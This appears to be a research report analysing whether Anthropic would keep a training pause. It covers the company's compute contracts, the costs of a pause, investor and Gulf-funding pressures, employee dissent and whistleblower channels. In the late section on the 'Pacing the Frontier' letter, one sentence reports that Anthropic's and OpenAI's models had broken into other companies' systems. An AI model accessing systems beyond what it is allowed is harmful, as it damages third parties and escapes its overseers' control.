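| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, until either side leaves; exits open in 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Yes, a minimum regardless of use |
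| Microsoft | $47.2 billion to $49.2 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Yes, for capacity Microsoft delivers |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Yes, once Nscale delivers |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Yes, but much of it lapses if Lambda cannot secure a site |
| AMD | Probably over $20 billion | First capacity in 2027 | No fixed sum, but no general right to leave |

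Anthropic left the total for its compute commitments blank in its October filing, and news outlets calculated the widely reported figure of about $800 billion. Tom's Hardware reached $782 billion to $807 billion by adding up the deals the company had named, including an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for further Google-designed chips from 2028. MarketWatch also got $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cautions that its sum mixes firm commitments with possible spending.

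Anthropic's own figure was higher. In November it disclosed commitments of $895.4 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026), and then about $900.9 billion in the 10 November amendment, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). Nearly all of the money is for computing and infrastructure, with payments running to 2045.

Under the reported terms, Anthropic's payments don't depend on whether it trains a model. If the company spends less with Google than it promised, it "must pay Google the difference", and its Amazon contract has similar terms, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be canceled* (2026). Most of the exit clauses apply only if the supplier fails to deliver or breaks the contract, so a safety pause at Anthropic would not trigger them. In an earlier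 draft of its prospectus, Anthropic said that about 80% of $518 billion in spending could not be canceled or had to be paid regardless of use.

SpaceXAI, the AI subsidiary of Elon Musk's SpaceX, is the main exception. The original deal in May 2026 set its fee at $1.25 billion a month, according to a SpaceX filing quoted by Willison (2026). Later agreements raised the fee to about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, which Anthropic expected to reach in December. Anthropic would pay the full $120.5 billion only if neither company left early. The no-cancellation periods end in January and March 2027, after which either company can leave on 90 days' notice.

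Anthropic signed most of these contracts after it dropped the pause commitment in February 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, excluding leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $265.6 billion by the end of June. The later contracts can't have forced Anthropic to drop the commitment, although its leaders may already have been planning them. They would make any long pause from now on more expensive.

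### Six weeks and twelve months without pretraining

Suppose Anthropic stops all pretraining on 1 December 2026 and SpaceXAI is already charging the full monthly fee. The table compares the payments with sales at the October pace and with two measures of cash.

| | Six weeks | Twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to SpaceXAI | $4.3 billion | $37.2 billion |
| Revenue at $81 billion a year | $9.3 billion | $81 billion |
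| Payments as a share of revenue | 46% | 46% |
| Payments as a share of June's cash | 3% | 28% |
| Payments as a share of cash including the share sales | 2% | 16% |

The twelve-month bill could be smaller if Anthropic gave notice at the first opportunity. One contract would then end in late April 2027 and the other in late June, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). Anthropic would still have to pay between $15.5 billion and $21.7 billion, depending on how the monthly fee is divided between the two contracts. SpaceX might not object, since Musk has said SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back, but Anthropic would give up chips it might want when the pause ended.

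A pause would cost Anthropic whatever it would have earned by using the chips to help produce the next model. Even the smaller sums are not really part of that cost, because Anthropic would owe SpaceXAI the same amount if it trained at full speed.

That loss could be larger than the compute bill. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by $10 billion in October alone. If it kept rising at that rate and a six-week delay set all of that growth back by six weeks, annualised revenue would be about $14 billion lower at any given date than without the delay. After a year, Anthropic would have lost about $14 billion in sales, more than three times what it would pay SpaceXAI for the six weeks. This estimate is pessimistic because it assumes that all growth comes from new models. Some of it comes from customers finding more uses for existing models, which a pretraining delay would not stop. The loss would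 also begin only when the delayed model would have gone on sale.

### Stopping training and stopping sales

Anthropic can still sell Claude during a training pause, and those sales are profitable. In the first half of 2026, it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and earned $16.3 billion from them. Tom's Hardware estimates that it kept 85 cents of each dollar after those costs, or 66 cents after also subtracting partner fees and marketing. Most of its compute spending went to training, research and its own use of Claude. Revenue from existing models could therefore cover much of the cost of a pause.

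A six-week halt to all sales, by contrast, would cost about $9.3 billion in revenue at the October pace, while most of the compute bill stayed the same. Many customers pay for what they use, so income from them would stop on the first day. Some might not come back. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that many of its largest customers had no long-term contract and could cut or stop their spending, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025.

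The policy never required that much in the ordinary case. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have replaced a dangerous model with a less capable one, so it would have lost only the customers unwilling to accept the older model. Their number would have depended mainly on what rivals were selling at the time.

### Why the obligations might override a pause

The argument that money would defeat a pause depends more on the growth Anthropic has already committed to than on the next six weeks. Tom's Hardware estimates that five of the largest contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver the capacity. That is more than twice Anthropic's annualized sales in the second quarter, and it exceeds the $81 billion annualized pace of October. Sales would have to grow by about a quarter from October's pace to cover those five contracts alone, before staff costs.

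One financing deal penalises slow growth directly. Anthropic may cover some of its chip leases by issuing up to $42 billion in convertible notes to Broadcom, normally at 9% interest. UA.News reports that if Anthropic misses revenue conditions in the agreement, the rate rises to 13% and the notes may convert into shares at 85% of the market price. A long pause that held revenue down could therefore make the leases more expensive and leave existing shareholders with a smaller stake.

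New models matter to that growth because rivals are close. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters of 2026, then grew by about 47% in the third. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slowdown partly to models that customers liked less than OpenAI's. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investors its growth had accelerated after it launched GPT-6 Astra and that it might cut prices further. If a few months with a weaker product can slow growth this much, a year without a new model could do serious damage.

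Mowshowitz, paraphrasing the filing after a close reading, says the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", in which AI does the research that produces better AI. He says Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not get there. If he is right, the company has told investors that its business depends on the same ability that makes a model "highly capable" under its policy and can trigger a duty to delay. A pause triggered by that ability would interrupt the business plan just as it began to work.

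The co-founders together hold about 10% of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, so if a pause lowered the share price by 10%, they would lose about $15 billion on paper. Current and former employees, and directors and officers outside the founding group, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading. Other holdings can be sold in stages after that, but most of the founders' shares can't be sold until late 2027. During the first year of trading, many of the people who would have to propose, assess or accept a pause will be waiting to sell shares.

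Outside investors cannot order Anthropic to keep training, since the founders hold just over half of the votes, but the company may need their money again. Goldman Sachs does not expect it to have a full year of positive free cash flow until 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* (2026), and Amodei has said he hopes to borrow at some point. Several investors are also suppliers. Amazon owns nearly 15% of the company and Google about 13%. Anthropic (2026) said in announcing its expanded compute deal with Amazon that Amazon was investing another $5 billion and might add up to $20 billion later. These companies sell Anthropic its chips, resell Claude and build competing models, and Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that their interests "may not be fully aligned" with its own.

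All of this adds to the pressure on the executives who interpret ambiguous test results, even if none of them ever decides that money matters more than safety.

### Cash, and chips that can do other work

Anthropic has enough cash to ease most of the financial concerns about a short pause. It could pay SpaceXAI for six weeks of idle compute with about 2% of that cash. Its third quarter is also reassuring, because sales grew by almost half in what was considered a bad quarter.

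Suppose a pause lasts a year or more, and revenue stays flat at $81 billion while the five large contracts reach their full average cost of $103 billion a year. If partner fees and marketing keep taking about 19 cents of each dollar of revenue, Anthropic would fall short by about $37 billion a year, and $236 billion would cover that shortfall for a little over six years. Salaries, interest and the smaller contracts would shorten that time, perhaps by a lot. So would falling revenue, which is more likely than flat revenue if rivals kept releasing better models. Leaving the SpaceXAI contracts would by itself cut costs by about $37 billion a year. Anthropic could apparently survive a year-long training pause, but it would probably emerge as a weaker company with angry shareholders.

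Anthropic could also use the chips to serve customers during a pause. It runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and says that customers have consistently wanted more than it could supply. In the first half of the year, it earned almost seven dollars of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute to serve customers. If chips released from training earned a quarter of that rate, $1 billion of compute would bring in about $1.7 billion. A short pause might then raise revenue for a while, and Anthropic would buy less of the short-term compute it gets at higher prices when demand exceeds supply.

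Anthropic has not disclosed its unmet demand, so outsiders can't tell how long this would work. It has also warned that new hardware may arrive before the revenue to pay for it. In a long pause, Anthropic would run out of waiting customers just as suppliers delivered more chips.

Anthropic could instead use the chips for safety work, such as testing models or improving its classifiers. That earns nothing directly, but it adds little to the compute bill, which Anthropic has to pay anyway, and it might shorten the pause. A third use is to keep improving finished models with reinforcement learning. This would protect sales better than safety work would, but it would undo part of the pause because the models would keep getting more capable.

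The reply to Mowshowitz's point about the business plan is less complete. He also read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. A month later, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next pretraining run, without waiting for its rivals to do the same. The prospectus was therefore a poor guide to whether its leaders would accept a short delay. But a short delay leaves the plan for automated research intact, whereas a duty to delay until the company had a strong safety argument might not.

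### What the share price showed

Investors seemed to take the delay well. On 30 November, the day Amodei announced it, Anthropic's shares closed at $106.45, up 15.9% from $91.88 the previous Friday. That added about $190 billion to the company's market value, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose*. The rise alone is not enough to show that the market rewards caution, or that fear of shareholders is no reason to avoid a pause.

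The shares did rise, but too much else happened that day to credit the delay. They joined a set of global MSCI indexes at the close, so funds that track those indexes had to buy them. An analyst had also estimated that annualised revenue could approach $89 billion by December. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%*, a machine-written alert, lists both as good news for the shares and the delay as bad news. finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Is Up Today* (2026) attributes the climb to a general rebound in AI stocks, after Anthropic's shares had fallen 26.5% in their first four days. The German market report *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) notes that some cybersecurity shares rose by about 10% the same day, and concludes that nobody can show that Amodei's essay caused the rally.

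The share price was also moving for reasons unrelated to training schedules. It fell as low as $73.85 on 25 November and reached a record $122.18 on 3 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. Swings that large could have hidden a drop of several per cent caused by the delay. Some investors also already knew about it, because Anthropic had disclosed a delay in its prospectus, which would probably have reduced the effect on the price.

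Anthropic announced a delay 11 days after its market debut and its share price did not crash, which is evidence against the fear that any delay would drive investors away. But that delay was only about six weeks, and Claude stayed on sale throughout. Karnofsky expected that meeting ASL-4 in time might have required a pause lasting years, and we have not yet seen how investors would react to one that long.

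## The 2025 memo on taking money from Gulf states

In July 2025, seven months before Anthropic dropped the pause commitment, Dario Amodei told employees in an internal Slack message that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. WIRED obtained the message. Anthropic had been wary of such money, and Amodei explained why it could not stay wary while its competitors accepted it. The message shows how he reasoned about a self-imposed limit once keeping it put the company at a disadvantage.

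### A limit that had cost nothing

The best-known example of the earlier caution dates from 2024, when the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its roughly 8% stake in Anthropic. The Block, citing CNBC, reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers and that its executives gave national security as the reason. The founders could reject buyers but were not involved in the sale, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*, and the proceeds were to go to FTX's customers. Refusing the Saudis therefore lost Anthropic no money, as long as someone else bought the shares.

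The refusal also did not cover the whole region. According to Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, Anthropic later accepted a UAE investment firm as a buyer of FTX's shares in Anthropic. UAE Preferred's *UAE Perspectives*, a promotional site, says that MGX, a technology investor launched by Abu Dhabi, first invested in Anthropic in 2024.

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that democracies need to set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world, partly so that authoritarian states cannot overpower them. That principle is about who should control AI, and it doesn't settle whose money a company may accept. Before the memo, Anthropic had one refusal on record but no published rule about investors.

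### What Amodei told the staff

Amodei's main reason was the amount of money available. He estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and said it would be "substantially harder to stay on the frontier" without access to it.

Amodei also thought Anthropic's restraint was helping its rivals. Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had accompanied President Trump on a tour of the Gulf that May, and Anthropic had not. A state-owned UAE investment group was backing OpenAI's $500 billion data centre project. Amodei described a "race to the bottom", in which companies gained a lot by getting closer to Gulf governments. The industry had no common position against this, so Anthropic was "stuck with it as an individual company". He wanted to recover some lost ground "while remaining less objectionable" than the other companies.

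Amodei accepted that the investments would enrich dictators and called this "a real downside", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. He then wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. That is true, but Anthropic had never followed a principle that sweeping. A narrower one, such as taking no money from governments that Anthropic doesn't want setting the terms for AI, would have been harder to dismiss.

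Amodei proposed a new limit to replace the old one. Anthropic would accept only "narrowly scoped", "purely financial" investments that gave the investors no leverage over the company. This would presumably rule out promising to build data centres in the region in return for money. But he acknowledged that investors who might contribute to future rounds would still have "some soft power", which could make their other requests harder to resist. He also worried that Anthropic might not get the largest sums without agreeing to some of those requests.

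Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* treated the memo as a sign that even companies that had promoted themselves as ethical were abandoning their ethics for funding. The change was a retreat, and Amodei didn't deny it. But a company can relax its rules about whose money it takes without relaxing those about which models it releases, so the memo doesn't establish that Anthropic would abandon its other limits.

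### The money that followed

About six weeks later, Anthropic named the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, as a significant investor in its September 2025 round. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) described Middle Eastern sovereign wealth as a source of capital that Anthropic had previously ignored. In February 2026, Anthropic listed MGX among the firms co-leading its next round, and QIA (2026) announced that it had increased its investment. MGX also joined the May 2026 round, according to The National (2026).

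| Date | Amount raised from all investors | Valuation | Gulf funds named |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | QIA, as a significant investor |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | MGX, as a co-lead; QIA |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | MGX |
| November 2026 (share sale) | $81.3 billion | About $2 trillion at its first-day high | MGX |

It is hard to tell how much of this came from the Gulf. According to Maceda's *Qatar backs US firm Anthropic's $13bln fundraise*, QIA did not disclose how much it put into the September round. Anthropic named the funds in its announcements but did not give their shares of the total.

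Anthropic's stock market debut gives a rough lower limit on the size of MGX's stake. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) cites an MGX spokesperson who put the firm's unrealised gain at about $20 billion at the first day's closing price of $97.17. The stake's value also includes what MGX paid for it, so the stake was worth over $20 billion, or at least about 1% of the company. Amazon and Google each own far more. American rules require a prospectus to name holders of more than 5% of a class of voting shares, so it would not have to name a fund with 1% or 2%.

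Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed that October, does show how little formal power such a stake carries. Ordinary Class A shares carry one vote each, and Class N shares, held mainly by business partners, normally carry none. The Long-Term Benefit Trust generally chooses a majority of the directors. The founders hold a majority on other matters, and Bercea points out that this leaves all Class A shareholders together with only 49.9% of the general vote. The Gulf funds could not take control of Anthropic even if every other outside shareholder sided with them.

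The "purely financial" limit appears to have held as far as formal control is concerned. The soft power that worried Amodei is harder to assess. Within seven months, MGX went from an investor Anthropic hoped to attract to a co-leader of a $30 billion round, and it then invested twice more. Each investment gave Anthropic another reason to stay on good terms with MGX. *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Anthropic's stock market debut came as a UAE delegation was seeking closer ties with American companies. None of this shows that a Gulf investor asked Anthropic for a concession or got one, but such influence would rarely be visible from outside.

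### The resemblance to the case against pausing

Anthropic's argument against pausing alone has much the same structure as Amodei's argument for taking Gulf money. In both, Anthropic would lose its place near the front by holding back while less careful companies kept going, so the harm would mostly happen anyway unless a limit applied to everyone. Until such a limit exists, Anthropic goes ahead with some restrictions of its own and acknowledges the downsides.

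Anthropic's reasoning had changed considerably by 2025, as its use of the phrase "race to the bottom" shows. In the first version of the policy, Anthropic used the phrase to explain why it would not treat other companies' dangerous models as an excuse for its own. In the memo, Amodei still regretted the race, but he used the phrase to explain why Anthropic had to do some of what the other companies were doing.

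The argument is weaker than it sounds, whether it is applied to money or to models. It holds only if abstaining would have hurt Anthropic badly and prevented little, and neither is obvious.

The cost is uncertain because other investors were also eager. Mowshowitz calculates from the prospectus that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had nearly all of it, which suggests it could have done without the Gulf's share up to that point. By November, orders for its shares had reached nearly seven times the number on offer, according to Gulf News, Varghese's newspaper. Amodei could not have known any of this in July 2025, and a large cash reserve may have helped Anthropic secure its compute contracts. Fewer bidders in the private rounds might also have lowered its share price. But the outcome suggests he overestimated how badly Anthropic would need the Gulf's money.

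Anthropic could not have kept Gulf money out of AI by turning MGX away, because MGX could have put more into Anthropic's competitors. MGX co-led a $122 billion round for OpenAI and also invested in Musk's xAI. But Anthropic could have reduced how much the investors earned. Suppose a fund would turn $5 billion into $25 billion by investing in Anthropic, but into only $15 billion by investing in a rival. Refusing the fund would deny it $10 billion, though it would still make a large profit from the rival.

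The "others will do it anyway" argument is even weaker when the danger is a government gaining leverage over Anthropic itself. That leverage is no less harmful if the government also has influence over OpenAI, and Anthropic would have avoided it entirely by refusing the money, whatever its rivals did. The marginal risk argument has the same weakness when the danger is sabotage inside the company.

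### Where the comparison breaks down

Selling a minority stake is much less dangerous than releasing an unsafe model. A Gulf fund with 1% of Anthropic's shares and little say in its decisions can't use that stake to make a pathogen. The harm comes slowly, through profits and perhaps influence, and Anthropic can respond by refusing the fund's money next time. A model that helps someone start an epidemic could kill a great many people before the company could correct its mistake. Amodei could consistently think that competition justifies the smaller harm but not the larger one. He might also see the money as a way to keep a careful company among the leading developers, where its refusal to release something would matter more.

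Anthropic also broke no published commitment by taking the money. It had turned down Saudi buyers, and the memo was about the UAE and Qatar. Nobody therefore had to propose an amendment, consult the trust or explain a change log. In the earlier terms for precommitments, R, the burden of rewriting the rule, was low because no written rule existed. A published promise to pause should be harder to abandon, so the memo is only modest evidence about whether Anthropic would keep one. But Anthropic abandoned its published promise seven months later, using similar reasoning, so publishing the limit was not enough to keep it in place.

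The better parallel may be how the two limits began. Anthropic took its stand against Saudi money when doing so required no sacrifice, and changed its approach to the region once it wanted the capital for itself. The pause commitment also required little sacrifice in 2023, when Anthropic's models were well below the trigger, and the company gave it up once a long pause was a real prospect. We can't infer much about how committed Anthropic was to either limit from the fact that it kept them while that was easy.

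Anthropic's leaders kept to at least one limit their competitors didn't share when they delayed pretraining for six weeks. That delay was short, whereas the memo concerned a source of money they expected to need for years, so giving it up would have been a much larger sacrifice.

Amodei's candour also counts in his favour. Before the September investment, he told employees about the decision's drawbacks, including the risk that his new limit would erode. That gave them a chance to object and a standard for judging later deals. But the public learned of his reasoning only because someone leaked the memo. Version 3 requires disclosures on marginal risk, so outsiders would not have to depend on a leak, though they would still be reading the company's own account.

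## Staff and reputation as forces for keeping a pause

The pause commitment and the refusal of Saudi money both lasted while they required little sacrifice. A promise can survive beyond that point if people have relied on it and can hurt the company for dropping it. The harm they can do accounts for much of R, the term in the earlier inequality for what the company loses by rewriting a rule. Anthropic should be more exposed to this pressure than most companies, since many of its employees joined because of its reputation for safety and its competitors would gladly hire them.

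### How people could make a broken promise expensive

Resignation is the most direct way for staff to make breaking a pause less worthwhile. Suppose Anthropic has promised to wait three months for better security, and its leaders would rather not. If 30 of the people who know how to train the next model would quit in response, breaking the promise might delay the model by three months anyway and gain the leaders nothing. But this deters the leaders only if they expect the resignations before they decide. Each of the 30 also has to believe that the others will leave, because a researcher who quits alone loses a job and probably doesn't delay the model.

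Employees who stay can raise objections with colleagues, with the board or in public. They have seen the test results, so their complaints are harder to dismiss than the same complaints from a campaigner.

Outsiders react more slowly, and they react to the company's record. A bank choosing an AI supplier can't inspect how the model was trained, so it may judge partly by whether the company keeps its word. A graduate with several job offers may do the same. Amodei's account of recruiting, described earlier, is that competitors adopt a practice after a few recruits say they chose Anthropic because of it. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and he compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because nobody has to organise it.

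To protect a pause promise, this process would have to run in reverse, with recruits turning Anthropic down because it had weakened its promise and telling it so. They would also need a competitor with a firmer promise to join. If every company's promise is equally loose, a disappointed researcher can only put up with it or leave the industry, and leaving gives no rival an advantage. Customers might even discourage a pause, since a company that pauses will be selling an older model for a while.

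### What employees can see and report

Staff can object only to what they know about. Under version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic promises to give final, unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, and minimally redacted ones to all staff with regular clearance. Two hundred is a few per cent of the workforce, but too many people for executives to count on them all to stay silent if a report is plainly wrong. Anthropic also notes that these readers can raise concerns if the public version omits too much for outsiders to judge its conclusions.

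An employee who thinks Anthropic has broken the policy can report it anonymously or by name. The possible recipients include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer, and must include a board member if the complaint is about the officer. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, to protect the employee from retaliation, and to update the board every quarter on all such reports, including those it could not substantiate. If Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and "may" tell the public.

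Anthropic also limits its use of non-disparagement clauses, which forbid people to criticise an employer. It promises not to impose them in a way that would discourage current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. Anyone offered an agreement with such a clause can still raise safety concerns and reveal that the clause exists.

These channels would help if an executive secretly launched a model without its classifiers. They are much less useful to someone who thinks Anthropic should pause when the policy doesn't require it, because there is no breach to report. Version 3.0 made such cases more common by removing most of the compulsory pauses. The promise about criticism also doesn't release staff from confidentiality, so a researcher may say in public that a model frightens her but probably can't publish the test results that would persuade others. Anthropic has no duty to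 publish the number of reports it receives, so outsiders can't tell whether staff use the system.

### After the February 2026 rewrite

Anthropic tested these pressures when it withdrew the pause commitment, which some employees had reportedly described to outsiders as binding. No public exodus of staff followed, and seven months later Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Anthropic had "largely avoided" the kind of public resignation over safety that had troubled OpenAI. Karnofsky publicly defended the rewrite, and its best-known critics worked outside Anthropic.

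Mrinank Sharma, who led the Safeguards Research Team and had worked on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, announced on 9 February that he was leaving, two weeks before the rewrite. His was the most prominent safety resignation of that winter. Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* quotes Sharma as writing that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". The longer extract in PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* sounds less like an accusation, since Sharma says he had seen the same failing in himself and throughout society. Landymore found the letter "painfully devoid of specifics", so it is poor evidence of a protest against the rewrite, even if Sharma knew that one was coming.

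VKTR's *A World in Peril* reports that another safety researcher, Dylan Scandinaro, left that month to become OpenAI's Head of Preparedness. A move like that takes a skilled person away from Anthropic, though it may well make OpenAI safer.

Sales grew rapidly after the rewrite, with no sign that customers minded it. They might have grown faster if Anthropic had kept the promise, but an effect too small to notice would hardly have deterred the board. People also kept joining the company. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI, arrived in about May. One hire is weak evidence about recruitment in general, but his case became important later.

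Anthropic was also earning goodwill for its standoff with the Pentagon, which wanted permission to use AI models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that hundreds of employees at the two companies urged their employers to join Anthropic in refusing. This is close to the process Amodei describes, in which one company's stand puts pressure on others through their staff. But it also suggests why reputation may not protect any particular promise. Outsiders tend to judge a company as a whole, so they may care more about a refusal they can easily understand than about the loss of a clause that few people had read.

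### Two resignations over the race

Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026, after four months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before any of his shares in the company would have become his to keep. He gave up money by leaving, which makes his stated reasons easier to believe. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he criticised that company as well.

Nolan believes that Anthropic's staff understand the dangers but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they think no rival would be as responsible. He called the safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, but, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out, he did not call it fake. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that a company under pressure to race would have to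 cut corners or skip steps in oversight. His complaint was about where the race was heading. Anthropic had dropped the pause commitment before he arrived, so he can't have been objecting to the loss of a promise he had relied on when he joined.

Coxon's post, which had over 115 million views within days, said that many executives and senior researchers sound more sensible in the press than in private, where they express fear, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Two team leaders at Anthropic then backed parts of the post under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. This is decent evidence that Anthropic's staff feel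 able to speak frankly about risk. These statements were fairly easy to make, though, because Amodei talks about grave dangers himself and Hubinger added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best.

Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024 and led an internal research infrastructure team, left around the end of August. He published his reasons on 26 November in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), writing that he was disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for any decision that risked Anthropic falling behind. He argues that employees who think their company is more likely than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and find compromises on safety easier to justify.

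According to *Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of his letter, he gives the weakened pause commitment as an example. This makes his the clearest case of a departure connected to the rewrite. But he stayed for about six months after the rewrite, and the pause commitment was one of several examples he gave. He also credited Anthropic with bringing in outside evaluators and delaying its next pretraining run.

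It is hard to trace any pause to Coxon or Zarkesh. Coxon's post appeared in September, and Amodei published his first essay on pacing AI later that month, but Amodei had already signed an open letter on the subject in July. Zarkesh's letter appeared four days before Amodei announced the pretraining delay, but Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its prospectus, so the letter can't have prompted it.

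### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", was a statement by employees of the leading AI companies. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories on 28 July, the day of publication. The list had 1,134 entries, some anonymous, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the total was above 1,200 by the next day. It later passed 1,300.

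About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed the open letter (546 of 5,567), compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, according to a count quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The count divides signatures by headcounts from LinkedIn. The figures are rough, and thezvi thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people.

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. thezvi considers this one of the letter's strengths, because people could sign it whether or not they thought it was time to slow down.

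The letter put little pressure on Anthropic's leaders, because Amodei, Kaplan and several other co-founders had signed it and the company endorsed it. The signatories also wrote that every company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, which is close to Anthropic's own reason for dropping the pause commitment. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a similar emerging consensus that no laboratory can risk slowing down by itself. The letter would therefore have supported an executive who opposed a lone pause more than an employee who wanted one.

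The letter may still matter later, because employees who would resign only as part of a group can now see that hundreds of colleagues share at least some of their concerns. Nolan also writes that Anthropic and OpenAI paused some training that summer partly in response to such concerns, though their models had recently broken into other companies' systems, which was reason enough to pause on its own. Nearly a quarter of the signatories on the first day's list were anonymous, even though their request was fairly mild. Presumably fewer people would openly sign a demand that their own company stop.

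### Shares, and who is left

Employees who own shares lose money if a pause lowers the price. The shares that employees and other insiders could sell on the first day of trading were worth about $26 billion at the offer price. Vesting also discourages resignation, because a researcher who leaves gives up her unvested shares. Once she owns shares she can sell, she can better afford to leave, so the November listing may have made it easier for long-serving staff to resign on principle. Newer staff would still give up a lot of unvested shares.

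People who resign also lose their influence inside the company. Suppose 50 of 500 researchers would refuse to train a model they thought unsafe. If 30 of them leave over earlier, smaller disappointments, only 20 remain when a refusal would matter, and Anthropic may have replaced the others with people who worry less. A concerned employee therefore has a good reason to wait for a more important occasion before resigning, but can easily keep putting it off for the same reason.

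Zarkesh's account raises a further problem: staff who care about safety may not want a pause. According to 杨, he realised only after leaving how much motivated reasoning had shaped his judgement, because he had been surrounded by clever, well-meaning people with similar biases. For example, he thought Anthropic was inclined to treat OpenAI's release of data from its pretraining as a competitive tactic, when it could have been a sincere attempt at cooperation. Coxon similarly told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China.

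If Zarkesh and Coxon are right, people who joined Anthropic for safety reasons may be especially receptive to the argument that a pause would hand the lead to someone worse. One executive justified the rewrite to TIME by saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Many employees probably already agreed. But Zarkesh and Coxon are both critics who left, and colleagues who stayed may have examined the argument carefully and found it sound.

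A long pause would also test whether employees who came mainly to build the most capable models would stay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects before the six-week delay, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others during it, according to Mathur. Researchers may accept or even welcome such a move for six weeks, but after a year some would probably look for work at a competitor that was still training models.

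### OpenAI in November 2023

In 2023, most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave together to bring back their chief executive. On 17 November, the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Within five days, OpenAI had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who removed him left the board.

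The threat was credible because nearly everyone joined it and Microsoft had offered them all jobs, so nobody risked much by signing. Money may have played a part, since employees expected to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Many were also loyal to Altman or thought the board had explained itself badly. The dispute was not about a pause, and Emmett Shear, who briefly replaced Altman, denied that the board had acted over any specific disagreement on safety. So the employees were not opposing caution, but they did defeat a board that was trying to restrain a chief executive.

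A similar conflict could arise at Anthropic if the board wanted a pause and Amodei did not. Employees who trust him, want Anthropic to lead and own its shares might well side with him. If Amodei wanted the pause, the same loyalty would help him carry it out, even if investors complained. To restrain him, many employees would have to stop trusting his judgement on safety and act together. So far, about a tenth of Anthropic's employees have signed a letter that Amodei also signed, while more than nine in ten at OpenAI threatened to quit to get Altman back.

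## Corporate form and law as forces for keeping a pause

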